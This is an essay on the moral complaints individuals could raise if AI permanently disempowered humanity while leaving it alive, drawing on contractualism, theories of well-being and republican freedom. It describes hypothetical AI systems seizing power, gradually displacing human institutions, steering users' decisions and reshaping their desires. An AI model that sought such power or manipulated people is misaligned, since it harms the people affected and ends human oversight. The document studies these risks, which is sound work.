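# What individuals could complain of if AI permanently disempowered humanity without killing it

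## What is a non-lethal AI catastrophe, and what is an individual complaint?

Permanent disempowerment is a possible outcome of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in which humans survive but lose meaningful influence over their lives or their civilisation, with no realistic way to regain it. Researchers who study extreme risks from AI usually class it, along with human extinction, as an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that permanently destroys humanity's future potential or drastically curtails it. They tend to do so because they think a future that people no longer steer would contain far less total value than one they do.

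On a claims-based moral view, we instead decide between two options by asking what objection each affected individual could raise, and comparing those objections without first adding them all into a single sum. Philosophers have developed these views mostly through cases of life and death. Emma Curran's *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025) applies them to AI, but the AI disaster in its example is fatal.

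A person who is killed has an obvious complaint, but it is much less clear what people could complain of if AI disempowered them and left them all alive, well fed and perhaps richer than before. Almost nobody has published on that question directly, so an answer has to draw on related work on AI and power, when many smaller claims can outweigh a large one, political freedom and social equality, colonial rule, and the ethics of defensive killing.

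### The meaning of permanent disempowerment

Writers on AI use "disempowerment" in several ways. Leonard Dung, in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, argues that AI will bring about "the permanent disempowerment of humanity, e.g. human extinction, by 2100", so Dung counts extinction as a form of disempowerment. At the other extreme, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) applies the word to single conversations with AI assistants. In its example, someone is deciding whether to support a local project that would clear a forest, and the conversation pushes her, without her noticing, towards a view that is not her own. She can change her mind the next day, whereas survivors of the catastrophe discussed here could not undo their disempowerment.

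*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), an analysis of possible failures, sets two conditions for a non-lethal AI catastrophe: humanity must lose meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, and it must permanently lose the realistic means of restoring that influence. Dependence on machines is not enough, and neither is a temporary loss of control. People already delegate many decisions while keeping the power to change the rules, and they can have influence in this sense without supervising every machine. They need a practical ability, through working institutions, to shape the aims of the systems around them, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements. They could lose this ability while remaining numerous and prosperous, and while the outward forms of authority stayed in place.

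The second condition, permanence, is harder to establish, because fifty years without control do not prove that control will never return. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a claim of permanence needs separate evidence about why humanity would remain unable to recover control.

Their definition treats humanity as a single group. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales divides the loss into three forms, which makes it easier to see what a particular person might lose.

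Bales begins with domination, which is illegitimate power over others. One party has power over another if it can get the other to do things she would not otherwise do. A good basketball coach has such power over a team, but it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers the players, because they consent to it and it serves their interests. A party can dominate others without using its power. AI systems that ran the armed forces and the economy, and that nobody could hold to account, would dominate a population even if they never gave it an order. Bales allows that some people will not see unused power as disempowering, and concentrates on its active exercise. The broader reading, which counts unused power too, belongs to republican political philosophy, where freedom means not being subject to such power.

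Incapacitation is the loss of the practical ability to build a flourishing life. It would happen if AI systems took so much land, energy or money that people could no longer get food and shelter, or changed the world in ways that made friendship and meaningful activity very hard to find.

Finally, disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over how civilisation develops. AI systems would play the key part in determining how society changes, and no election, public consultation or human dictator would make a difference.

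A person can suffer one of these losses without another. Someone who has money, friends and absorbing hobbies, but lives in a world where no human decision counts for anything, is disenfranchised but hardly incapacitated. Bales deliberately leaves open how bad each form of disempowerment is and whether some might even be welcome, noting that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from a democracy's.

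### Sudden takeover and gradual displacement

On the sudden route, AI systems seize power for themselves. In the argument Bales summarises, AI progress may speed itself up, as AI tools help to build better ones and profits pay for more research. AI systems would then outperform people in many fields, outnumber them, and operate within armies and markets. Some would pursue goals, either because developers designed them to or because training had that effect. Money, technology and political control help with almost any goal, so these systems would tend to acquire them. Until someone works out how to give AI the right goals, there is no assurance that the systems would use this power with any regard for people. Bales takes the possibility seriously but doubts that AI will seek power without limit. Even powerful AI might not disempower humanity. An AI system has reason to control people only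 while their labour is useful or their resistance dangerous, and neither may be true for a very capable system. Such a system might also gain more from trade than from force. The worst outcomes are more likely if AI systems have long-term, large-scale goals, because even slight human interference would then get in the way. Bales considers it an open question whether they will have such goals.

On the gradual route, humanity loses power without anyone seizing it or planning the outcome. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well in large part because they needed people to run them. Firms needed workers, who then had wages to spend; labour's share of American output has stayed at around 60 per cent for more than a century. States needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and the officials could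 refuse an order. If AI does the work instead, firms and states have less reason to look after people, and strikes and protests lose their force. Firms and governments that limit their use of AI to preserve human control fall behind those that do not. States that live on oil revenue already answer less to their citizens than states that live on taxes, which is some evidence for the mechanism, though on a far smaller scale. Remedies can also make matters worse. If a government supports its jobless citizens out of taxes on AI profits, they become dependent on the state as it stops needing them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms. They add that the process could end in extinction, because human beings need substantial resources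 to live.

### How many people would survive

Forecasts on this point are guesses and vary widely. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), puts the chance of literal extinction after a takeover at about 25 per cent and expects about half of all living people to die. Extinction accounts for about 25 percentage points of the second figure. In the remaining three quarters of cases, about 35 per cent of people die, which adds roughly another 25 points.

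The main reason to expect survivors is that keeping people alive would take the AIs little time and few resources. Greenblatt estimates that it would probably delay their industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually command. Even a very weak motive to spare people might therefore be enough, and Greenblatt puts the chance that such a motive exists and is enough at about 70 per cent. Many of the expected deaths would happen during the takeover itself, when killing people may help the AIs win. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and one reader replied that the chance of AIs caring even a little was no more than 10 to 15 per cent.

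In these figures, Greenblatt counts as dead anyone whom the AIs turn into an extremely different person without her informed consent, for instance by rewiring her brain so that she approves of them. The survivors therefore exclude some people whom a doctor would pronounce alive. Greenblatt defines takeover as misaligned AIs, controlled by no human group, seizing effectively all power by means other than honest trade. So the figures don't cover most of the gradual route, or a world in which a few humans rule through AI.

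A critic of Greenblatt's estimate expects AI to kill either very few people or almost everyone. The critic argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and either they would win early or the AI would have reason to kill the rest. Defences such as armies, hospitals and power grids tend to limit damage until they fail, and then losses rise sharply. The critic gives a 63 per cent chance that AI kills fewer than one person in a hundred, a 29 per cent chance that it kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, and an 8 per cent chance of anything in between. The 63 per cent includes futures in which no takeover happens. Given a takeover, the critic expects about 89 per cent of people to die. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book argues that smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone, are more pessimistic. According to the magazine Arc, Yudkowsky puts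 the odds of doom at 99.5 per cent and Soares puts them above 95 per cent.

So survival is not the expected result of a takeover, but it shouldn't be dismissed, because even at 89 per cent the expected number of survivors is in the hundreds of millions. Gradual disempowerment needs a separate estimate, and hardly anyone has offered one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgements of 272 experts, lists loss of human agency and autonomy as a separate risk. One respondent gave a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic result if present trends continue and 5 per cent with practical countermeasures, citing gradual disempowerment among the reasons. That is one expert's opinion, but it gives some idea of the size of the worry.

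### Four ways to live without power

What a survivor could complain of depends on the life she is left with. Four scenarios mark out the range.

*Comfortable wards* are rich and safe but have no say. Machines run the economy and the state, and people enjoy better medicine and entertainment than anyone has today. They may still vote, but the result changes nothing.

*Controlled subjects* live under constant surveillance. An automated security service predicts protests and stops them before they begin, and the law has grown too complicated for people to follow without a machine's help. They may have enough to eat, but they cannot travel, organise or build freely.

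*Marginal survivors* are poor, and those in power ignore them, though nobody sets out to oppress them. AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers stop making things the survivors need because it is unprofitable.

*Subjects of a few humans* live under a small group that rules through AI. Unlike earlier tyrants, this group does not need soldiers and clerks, who could desert or refuse. Its rule might begin undramatically. A respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* imagines people handing more and more of their decisions to tools owned by the two leading AI companies, which gives the companies' owners more influence.

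The first three scenarios correspond fairly closely to outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, with the wards as the end point of relative disempowerment. The last fits the definitions less well. If a handful of people steer civilisation, humanity as a species still has influence over it, so by Bales's definition it is not disenfranchised. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge a similar gap, since their measure of human agency leaves open how influence is distributed among people. Yet each of the billions of subjects has lost as much say as she would have lost to a machine. Bales accepts that a group of humans who seized power through AI would disempower everyone else, and sets the case aside only to concentrate on takeover by AI systems. On claims-based views, what each subject could complain of does not depend on whether her rulers are human, which is a reason to count the scenario as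 permanent disempowerment wherever the subjects have no realistic way back. This is an inference from the logic of such views, and Bales does not make it.

### What a complaint is

Suppose a government must decide whether to permit an AI system that might lead to one of these futures. A complaint is one person's objection to an option because of what that option does to her. A "claim" is the same objection expressed as a demand for help or protection. For example, a woman with a complaint against permitting the system has a claim to the safeguards that would stop it.

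The idea of an individual complaint is best known from the contractualism of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, his view is roughly that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and that a person may reject a principle only on her own behalf. She must also consider how the alternatives would affect others, and a reasonable person drops her objection if every alternative would burden someone else more than the principle burdens her.

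A complaint must be addressed to someone who owes the complainer a justification. In the AI case that is whoever chooses the policy, who need not be the AI, so it doesn't matter whether an AI system has intentions or can be blamed. Epidemics are similar. *Civil Disobedience in Times of Pandemic* argues that lockdowns need a moral justification because they restrict basic freedoms, and it draws on contractualism for one. Citizens can demand reasons from the government that confines them or leaves them exposed, though not from the virus. If disempowerment is gradual, there may be thousands of choosers, each of whom did something sensible at the time. Even then, people can complain to the legislators and company boards who decide whether to leave the competitive pressure in place.

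For Curran, a person has a complaint if her well-being would be higher or lower under some available option, and the strength of the complaint depends on the size of the effect. In *On Limited Aggregation*, the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve holds that a claim is stronger the more its holder would gain from help and the worse off she would be without it. Suppose two people would each lose 20 points on some scale of well-being, one falling from 90 to 70 and the other from 30 to 10. The second has the stronger claim because she would end up worse off. On this account, a marginal survivor will usually have more to complain of than a comfortable ward.

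The ward may have a complaint even if she lives better than her parents did, because the relevant comparison is with how she would live under the policymaker's other options. One of those may be a future with the same medicine and wealth in which people keep control. If she would be better off in that future, she loses something when the policymaker chooses a different one.

Scanlon thought that complaints can rest on more than well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two ways of distributing the same burdens, one by lottery and one by race. Someone given a burden because of her race is no worse off materially than someone who loses the lottery, but she has an extra objection because the scheme fails to respect her status as a person. If complaints can rest on grounds like these, someone whom AI keeps comfortable but powerless might object to her position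 however pleasant her days are. Otherwise, she has to show that powerlessness makes her own life go worse. Much of the disagreement about non-lethal catastrophe depends on whether well-being is the only ground for complaint.

Probability matters too, since real policies mostly shift the odds. In Curran's example, a philanthropist named Arthur can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for each of a country's 100 million people, saving 50 lives in expectation. But if Arthur looks at each person's prospects in advance (the *ex ante* approach), every patient has a very strong claim and every citizen a very weak one. He could instead consider the claims of whoever would turn out to be harmed, discounted by the improbability of the harm (the *ex post*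 approach). Curran argues that interventions aimed at the far future do badly on both approaches. *If Contractualism, Then AMF* similarly concludes that contractualists should favour groups like the Against Malaria Foundation over work on existential risk, because such groups can help very poor people a lot and with high confidence.

A complaint against a small risk of disempowerment shrinks in the same way. It shrinks because disempowerment is unlikely, which doesn't affect how bad disempowerment would be. To compare it with death, we have to assume that both are equally likely.

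### Adding complaints and comparing them

Curran's Late Train case shows why the choice of method matters. A bystander sees a large driverless train heading for an unconscious man on the track. The train will kill him unless she pulls the brake lever next to her. Pulling it would make all the passengers, however many there are, somewhat late.

Suppose the man's death is a loss of *D* and each passenger's delay is a far smaller loss, *d*. The delays of *N* passengers add up to *N* × *d*, which is greater than *D* once *N* exceeds *D*/*d*. If death is a million times as bad as a delay, then on a simple adding-up view the bystander should let the man die to spare a million and one passengers a delay. Curran thinks the bystander clearly must pull the lever and save him, however many passengers there are.

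Pairwise comparison gives that answer. The bystander compares the man's complaint with each passenger's, one at a time, and the man's is much stronger every time, so the number of passengers doesn't matter. Curran gives two reasons for comparing complaints this way. First, nobody on the train suffers a million delays, so treating the total as a rival complaint means inventing a person who bears it. Second, weighing trivial harms against a man's life is arguably disrespectful to him. Even if a million delays are the worse outcome overall, on Curran's view it can still be wrong to let the man die to prevent them.

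The same comparison can be made with disempowerment in place of the delays. If death is even slightly worse for a person than life as a controlled subject, then under strict pairwise comparison we must save one person from death rather than spare eight billion people that life. Many people who would pull the lever to save the man on the track will find this hard to accept.

Limited aggregation is the view that weaker claims may be added together against a stronger one, but only if each is serious enough compared with the stronger claim. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a version on which we ought to save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than one person from death, but one person from death rather than any number from a very minor harm.

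## What does a person lose if AI leaves her alive and comfortable?

Some people doubt that a person who is comfortable but powerless has lost anything that matters. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, objects that the word "disempowerment" is used for two very different futures. In one, humans receive less than 1 per cent of all income but live well, while in the other they are poor and oppressed. He considers the first acceptable.

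In support of Barnett's view, people could receive a much smaller share of income and still be richer. If AI made the world economy a thousand times larger while the human share of income fell to 1 per cent, people's total income would be ten times what it is now. Similarly, aristocrats lost much of their relative power as industry grew, but they did not necessarily live worse, and most other people gained. Defenders of this view also compare future humans to retirees, who live on savings and pensions even though nobody needs their labour. Critics answer that human law could not bind a far more capable AI, and that AIs that invest better than people would end up owning all the capital.

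Those answers are about whether the comfort would last. Even if it did, having a small share of income is different from having no political say. Aristocrats who lost their privileges remained citizens, and retirees can vote. People who earned 1 per cent of world income but still made their own laws would not be disempowered in the sense used here. So Barnett is right that the word can cover too much. If a ward has a complaint, it has to be about something other than her share of income.

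### Control, range and prospects

A thirty-year-old woman who is training to be an epidemiologist and sits on her town council has some control over her own choices, such as where to live and what to believe. Several worthwhile lives are open to her, since she could still become a teacher or move abroad. She also has prospects, meaning her projects have some chance of succeeding and their success would matter to someone.

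She could lose her prospects while keeping everything else she has. Suppose she plans to protect people from epidemics, but machines come to detect and stop every outbreak within hours. She is still free to study disease, and she has plenty of other ways to spend her time, but she can no longer do what she planned. Serving on a council would be equally pointless if its votes changed nothing.

Controlled subjects lose all of these things, because surveillance and force limit what they do, what they could become and which plans can work. Marginal survivors may keep control of their choices, since nobody bothers to direct them. But poverty leaves them few good lives to choose from and makes most of their projects fail. Subjects of a few humans lose their political prospects, and their rulers decide how much else they lose. Comfortable wards may run their private lives much as they like, but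 they lose careers in which people are needed and any project that depends on political influence.

Wards could also give up control of their private choices without anyone taking it. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of conversations with AI assistants, gives early evidence of how this might start. In some of the conversations, the assistant wrote a complete script for a personal decision that depended on the user's values, and the user appeared to follow it word for word. Other users treated the assistant as an authority figure. All of these users could have ignored the advice, so they had not lost control in the way a controlled subject has. But a person who stops making such decisions for long enough may find it hard to start again.

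### How people fare without work

Some people already live without jobs, and a few groups among them are both comfortable and dependent on others. Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research on them in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*. Some studies suggest that unemployed people's day-to-day mood is on average about as good as that of people with jobs, because they have more leisure time and many people don't enjoy working. But they become significantly less satisfied with their lives as a whole, and their health suffers. In Denmark, which has a strong welfare system, mortality among people who lost their jobs when a plant closed was 79 per cent higher in the year of the loss and still 11 per cent higher twenty years later.

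Retirees do much better. In large American surveys, over 90 per cent say they are satisfied with their lives. Those who are not are mostly among the 20 to 30 per cent who feel they had no choice about retiring. People in this group report worse physical and mental health than people who retired willingly, even after researchers allow for differences in income and earlier health. This suggests that losing work hurts people much more when they have not chosen it, and people kept comfortable by AI would not have chosen it.

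However, when unemployed people reach retirement age, their well-being can rise although their income and daily routine stay the same. Chan and colleagues attribute this to social norms, since people expect a fifty-year-old to work but not a seventy-year-old. If nobody worked, nobody would need to feel ashamed of not working. A little purposeful activity also seems to help considerably, since older adults benefit from as little as one hour of volunteering a week. The first generation of wards might suffer badly, while their grandchildren might be as content as most pensioners are today. We therefore have to ask whether a thoroughly content ward has lost anything.

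### What a contented ward loses on three theories of well-being

The answer depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. Hedonists think only the pleasantness of her experiences counts. Desire theorists think her life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for her whether or not she wants or enjoys them.

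If the ward's days are exactly as pleasant as they would have been in an equally rich future under human control, a hedonist must conclude that she has no complaint. On the hedonist's view, well-being depends only on how pleasant or unpleasant a life feels, so it makes no difference to hers that machines make her decisions or that her projects are pointless. Hedonists can object to wardship only where it makes people bored, anxious or sad, and the studies of daily mood suggest that this effect could be small.

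On a desire theory, the epidemiologist has an obvious complaint while she still wants to protect people from disease, but a much less obvious one once she has stopped wanting to. She might have adapted by giving up a desire she saw no hope of satisfying, or an AI might have steered her over many years towards wanting only what it was willing to provide.

We then have to decide which desires to judge her life by. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a mathematical treatment of people who rely on an AI's advice, uses the goals a person had at the start. In simplified notation, its measure of her disempowerment is

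*D* = *A* − *B*

where *A* is what she could have achieved without the AI and *B* is what she can expect to achieve after relying on it. Her original goals set the scale for both. The paper applies this to people whose goals stay the same while their power shrinks, a condition it describes as "goals intact and hands tied". It leaves for later work the case in which the goals themselves move, and that is the case of the contented ward.

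Her case is hard because the same life as a ward can be a loss judged by her original goals and a gain judged by the goals she has now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that by her original goals her life would have scored 60 without the AI and scores 25 as a ward, a loss of 35 points. By her current goals, it might have scored 50 without the AI and score 90 as a ward, a gain of 40.

Neither a person's original goals nor her present ones are the right measure of loss in every case. If we always use original goals, we treat ordinary growth as a loss. A man who wanted to be rich at twenty and is happily teaching at forty has not been harmed by his modest salary. Someone born a ward of the AI also has no earlier goals to use. But if we always use present goals, an AI could get rid of any complaint by changing what the person wants. One compromise is to ignore desires that she would give up if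 she learned how she came to have them. That deals with many cases of manipulation, though a thorough enough manipulator could make her approve of the manipulation too. It does little about adaptation, because a woman who loses interest in politics after it becomes hopeless may understand what happened to her and still not mind.

On a desire theory, the contented ward's complaint is doubtful. People alive when the policymaker chooses, such as her grandmother, may have a better one, because they have not adapted yet and many of them would dislike what is coming. In an American poll that Chan and colleagues cite, 67 per cent of respondents said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. People alive at the time of the choice can object that wardship would frustrate desires they have now, even if they would later be content. Whether that objection lasts depends on whether a desire still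 counts after the person has lost it, which desire theorists dispute.

### Choosing what to value

A better explanation of what is wrong with engineered preferences may be that the person did not make the change herself. The philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen discuss changes of this kind in *Existentialist risk and value misalignment*, where they call choices that transform who we are as persons "existential choices". According to the abstract on PhilPeople, they argue that making AI safe by aligning its values is in tension with making AI that matches or exceeds human ability in all or many intellectual domains. Blackman summarises the reasoning in *Existentialist Risk*, a podcast episode with both philosophers: an AI with general intelligence would have the intellectual capacity needed for freedom, including the freedom to reject the values its makers gave it.

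There are two reasons to doubt this conclusion. Many people could reject the values they grew up with but never do, and an AI might be the same. An AI could also match humans in many intellectual domains but not in the ability to reject its values.

Tubert and Tiehen are concerned with the freedom of machines, so applying their idea to human wards takes a further step. If the ability to remake one's own values is an important part of a human life, then an AI that picks a ward's values for her deprives her of something, even if she likes the result. She can complain of this without showing that her old values were better than her new ones. But not every ward can make this complaint, because someone whom the AI leaves alone in private can still make existential choices, such as converting to a religion, becoming a parent or leaving a marriage.

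Even a very wise AI might not be able to make these choices for her better than she could. *Existential choices and practical reasoning*, another paper listed on the same PhilPeople page, describes an existential choice as a choice between outlooks that themselves determine what reasons a person has, so it is not a rational choice of the usual kind. If that is correct, there may be no right answer for the AI to find until she has chosen.

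### Achievement and autonomy

On an objective-list theory, the contented ward has a real complaint if the list includes something wardship takes away, most likely autonomy or achievement. She can keep friendship, knowledge, play and even some kinds of achievement. People still play chess although computers have long been far better at it, and a climber's ascent is no less impressive because a helicopter could have reached the summit. But she loses achievements whose value depended on somebody needing the result. The epidemiologist, for example, can still master her subject but can't use it to save anyone.

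*Varieties of Doom*, an essay on ways AI could go badly, extends this worry to personal life. Under the heading "Existential Ennui", it describes a feeling that the social world has ended, because AI can take over the social and emotional roles people play for one another as well as their practical ones. A ward might then feel that even her friends do not need her. This seems less certain than the loss of useful work, because people usually want the company of a particular friend, and a more attentive substitute doesn't obviously make that friend worthless to them.

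In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) describes the loss of autonomy as a harm "for which no reward can adequately compensate". Krook imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests. Because it makes better decisions than people do, they hand over one choice after another, from what to eat to whom to date. Institutions come to prefer its judgement and resist human decisions. People lose the skills they no longer use, and humanity ends up under something like a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian makes decisions for someone a court considers incapable of making them.

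Two comparisons support the claim that nothing could make up for this loss. American slaveholders defended slavery by saying that the people they enslaved were happy, and we rightly reject that defence. The singer Britney Spears, who spent thirteen years under a conservatorship, told a judge in 2021 that she just wanted her life back.

Neither comparison settles the case of the contented ward. Krook argues that a captive can never be truly happy, and quotes Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, on how enslaved people sang most when they were most unhappy. That is a powerful reply to the slaveholders, but it concerns how people felt, so a hedonist could accept all of it. Spears, too, was miserable. To show that autonomy matters in its own right, we need an example of someone who lacks it and does not suffer, but Krook denies that such a person could exist. Krook also says that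 it will become illogical for people to decide for themselves if they get worse outcomes by doing so. This is in tension with the claim that nothing can compensate for lost autonomy, which would make it logical to accept worse outcomes in order to keep it.

A more modest objective-list view avoids these problems by treating autonomy as one good among several. But the ward may say that she is happy and wants nothing else, and ask why anyone should judge her life by a list she does not accept. This objection is especially awkward for a claims-based view, where the complaint is supposed to be hers and she can normally waive it.

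### Complaints that do not depend on well-being

So far the ward has had to show that her life goes worse, but whether she must depends on how we define a complaint. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* defines complaints by well-being "for simplicity's sake" and does not argue that well-being is all a person may appeal to. Scanlon requires only that a person's reasons be her own, not reasons about the total or distribution of well-being in the world. Under either definition, the ward can't complain that a universe run by machines contains less value. But Scanlon's definition lets her object to how a decision treats her, even if it leaves her no worse off.

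If only well-being counts and hedonism is true, a contented person under AI control has no complaint against the policymaker. If an objective-list theory is true instead, she can complain that the policymaker could have given her a life with more achievement and more of her own decisions. On Scanlon's broader view, she can also complain that the policymaker put something else in charge of her life without asking her. She might also complain of domination, because the AI has power over her even if it never uses it.

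If she had freely agreed to the handover, understanding what it involved, she could no longer complain that nobody asked her, but her life would contain just as little achievement. This is some evidence that the two objections are distinct. If they are, we can count both, as long as we do not count the same loss of autonomy twice, once as a reduction in her well-being and again as disrespect.

The broader view makes complaints harder to compare. If every complaint is about well-being, we can in principle place wardship and death on one scale and see how far apart they are. An objection to being managed without one's agreement has no obvious place on that scale, so we have to judge its weight directly, and people will judge it differently. The narrower view is easier to apply, but it implies that a policymaker could answer every complaint about wardship by making sure the wards are well enough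 off. On a hedonist version, keeping them happy would be enough.

### Never being able to get it back

Permanence makes all these losses larger because they last longer, and it may also be a loss in itself. The best-known legal support for that idea is a prison case, *Vinter and Others v. the United Kingdom*. Three men serving life sentences for murder had no right to a review of their sentences, and, as The Irish Times' *Judgment* reports, they complained that imprisonment without hope of release was inhuman or degrading. The European Court of Human Rights (2013) agreed by 16 votes to one, holding that a life sentence must include the possibility of a review that considers whether continued detention is justified. The judges did not order anyone's release, and Justice Initiative's *Case Watch* stresses the difference between a right to a review and a right to go free.

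Two prisoners might both die in their cells after forty years, one having been refused release at regular reviews and the other never having had a review. On the court's reasoning, only the second can complain that his sentence left him no hope. So a person can lose something when others remove the possibility of change, even if nothing would have changed.

Two populations of wards might have identical daily lives, even if one could vote to take back control but never does, and the other has no such procedure. Only the second is permanently disempowered. This matters even to someone who is content, because she may not stay content. At fifty she might want the public life that did not interest her at thirty, and she would have no way to get it. Permanence therefore gives her a complaint that a desire theorist can recognise, although on an *ex ante* view it is only as strong as her chance of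 changing her mind.

Ordinary dependence already makes it harder for people to act when they change their minds. Chan and colleagues report that financial dependence on a spouse can make it harder to leave an unsatisfactory relationship. Losing skills would make acting harder still. Krook cites a survey of 319 office and professional workers in which those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking. The survey can't show that people permanently lose the ability to think critically, but if they did, a legal right to take back control might be of little use.

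The comparison with prison is imperfect. The prisoners wanted to get out, whereas a comfortable ward may not want to leave or think of herself as confined. The court was also applying a ban on inhuman and degrading treatment, and a pleasant life is hard to describe in those terms. In another respect the ward has the stronger case. The state had a reason to imprison the three men, and a review determines whether that reason still holds, whereas she has done nothing to justify anyone's control over her. Finally, the judges could direct their ruling at a government that had the power to change its law, but after a permanent disempowerment, the AI might be the only party able to give control back.

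## Is rule by a well-meaning AI still domination?

An AI with the power to give control back might be kind and might rarely use its power over people. Whether they would still have a complaint depends partly on what freedom is. On one common view, a person is free as long as nobody interferes with her choices, so an AI that left her alone would leave her free. Republican philosophers, who take their name from the ancient Roman republic, think she is free only if nobody is able to interfere with her as they please.

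### Freedom as non-domination

Philip Pettit has done the most to develop this view. In 1997 he gave three conditions for dominating power. One party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make.

Interference covers more than force. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says it includes removing an option, replacing it with a different one (for instance by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. Suppose a woman wants to write to a newspaper about how an AI manages her local river. The AI could block the letter, cut her income if she sends it, or convince her that the filthy water is clean.

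"Arbitrary" here means unchecked rather than random, since a slave who learns to predict his master's moods is no freer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, philosophers disagree about what kind of check is enough. Some think power is not arbitrary if it is reliably controlled by effective rules known to everyone. Others, including Pettit, think the people affected must control it themselves, directly or indirectly. The difference could matter if an AI ruled by a published code that neither it nor anyone else could change. On the first view it might not dominate anyone, but on the second it would, because people would have no say over the code.

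The standard example is a slave whose master means well and mostly leaves him alone. He is better off than a cruel master's slaves, but his master is still free to whip him at any time, so he does as he wishes only with his master's permission. Pettit gives a modern version, in which an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but chooses not to. The worker can speak freely only as long as her employer allows it.

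Pettit is concerned with this sort of power when it extends to the basic liberties, the choices that people in a given society need in order to flourish, such as where to live and whom to associate with. People have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A person can be dominated without knowing it, but whoever dominates her must know of their power. An AI that could shut off a city's water, but had not registered that it could, would not yet dominate the residents. Pettit counts as an agent any system that reliably achieves a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. This definition doesn't require consciousness, so a capable AI could probably dominate people even if it had no feelings.

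States interfere with everyone, for example through taxes and criminal law, but republicans accept them if citizens can check them. For Pettit, this means that citizens choose who governs and can contest decisions in the courts, in the media and through protest. They must also share this control equally enough to pass what he calls the tough-luck test. If the government builds a prison behind someone's house, she should have good reason to think that this was bad luck rather than a result of officials' hostility towards her.

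### Sparrow's argument about friendly AI

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky remarked in 1970 that, if we are lucky, intelligent machines might keep us as pets. In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow used Pettit's theory to argue that this would be a bad outcome however kind the owner. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, reconstructs the argument, which runs as follows in a slightly shortened form:

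1. Freedom is something we should want.
2. If so, we should want to live without anything that dominates us.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us.
4. A friendly superintelligent AI, meaning one that is far more intelligent than we are and well disposed towards us, could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
5. So we should not want a friendly superintelligent AI to exist.

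Luck argues that if life as a pet is bad, and is the best that superintelligence could bring, we can decide against building it without estimating the chance of something worse. Luck compares this to deciding whether to board a plane. People fly although a few planes crash, because nearly all arrive safely. If the best possible outcome were a hijacking that everybody survived after several traumatic days, nobody would need to know the odds before refusing to board.

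Sparrow argues that a friendly AI would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. This is a reply to the objection that the AI's power would not be arbitrary because it would interfere only when this was in our interests. The AI might ask people what they want and listen to their answers, but on the republican view a government must also lose its power if it fails to convince its citizens, who can overthrow it as a last resort. A superintelligent AI could presumably defeat any attempt to overthrow it, so it would listen only for as long as it chose to.

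Another reply is that engineers could build the AI so that it never wanted to harm us. Sparrow answers that we would still be at its mercy as long as it could harm us if it wanted to. We would keep our freedom only if the AI were unable to act against our interests. Sparrow doubts that we could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that something with permanently restricted desires would count as an agent or as truly intelligent. Making its goals permanent would also make any mistakes in them permanent.

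Sparrow may concede too much here. An AI that was unable to act against our interests would still have to decide what our interests were. In a passage that Luck quotes, Pettit calls it "an exemplar of domination" to impose one's own interpretation of someone's interests on her. On Pettit's account, then, we would not be free under such an AI unless we could correct its view of what is good for us.

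Pettit denies that this argument makes domination inescapable. He distinguishes between already having the power to interfere and possibly acquiring it later. A person's neighbours could harm her if they all joined forces, but they do not dominate her if they have never thought of doing so. By the same reasoning, an unfinished AI system creates a risk of domination, while an AI that knowingly controls the army already dominates people, however unlikely it is to attack them.

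### Luck's comparison with God

Luck replies that if Sparrow's argument works, a matching argument shows that we should not want God to exist. Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Goodness follows from these properties, because a being that knows which action is best and is free from irrational influences will always choose that action. Such a God could interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could prevent it. Yet many people want God to exist, including some who don't believe that God does. To accept Sparrow's argument and still want God to exist, they would need to find a relevant difference between God and a friendly AI.

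Luck goes through Sparrow's points looking for a relevant difference between God and a benevolent AI. God's goodness is not one, because Sparrow denies that benevolence prevents domination. God might consult people before acting, but they could not overthrow either God or the AI, and they could not look God in the eye as an equal. A perfectly good God is unable to want anything evil, yet believers still regard God as an agent, so perhaps an AI that was unable to want to harm us could be an agent too.

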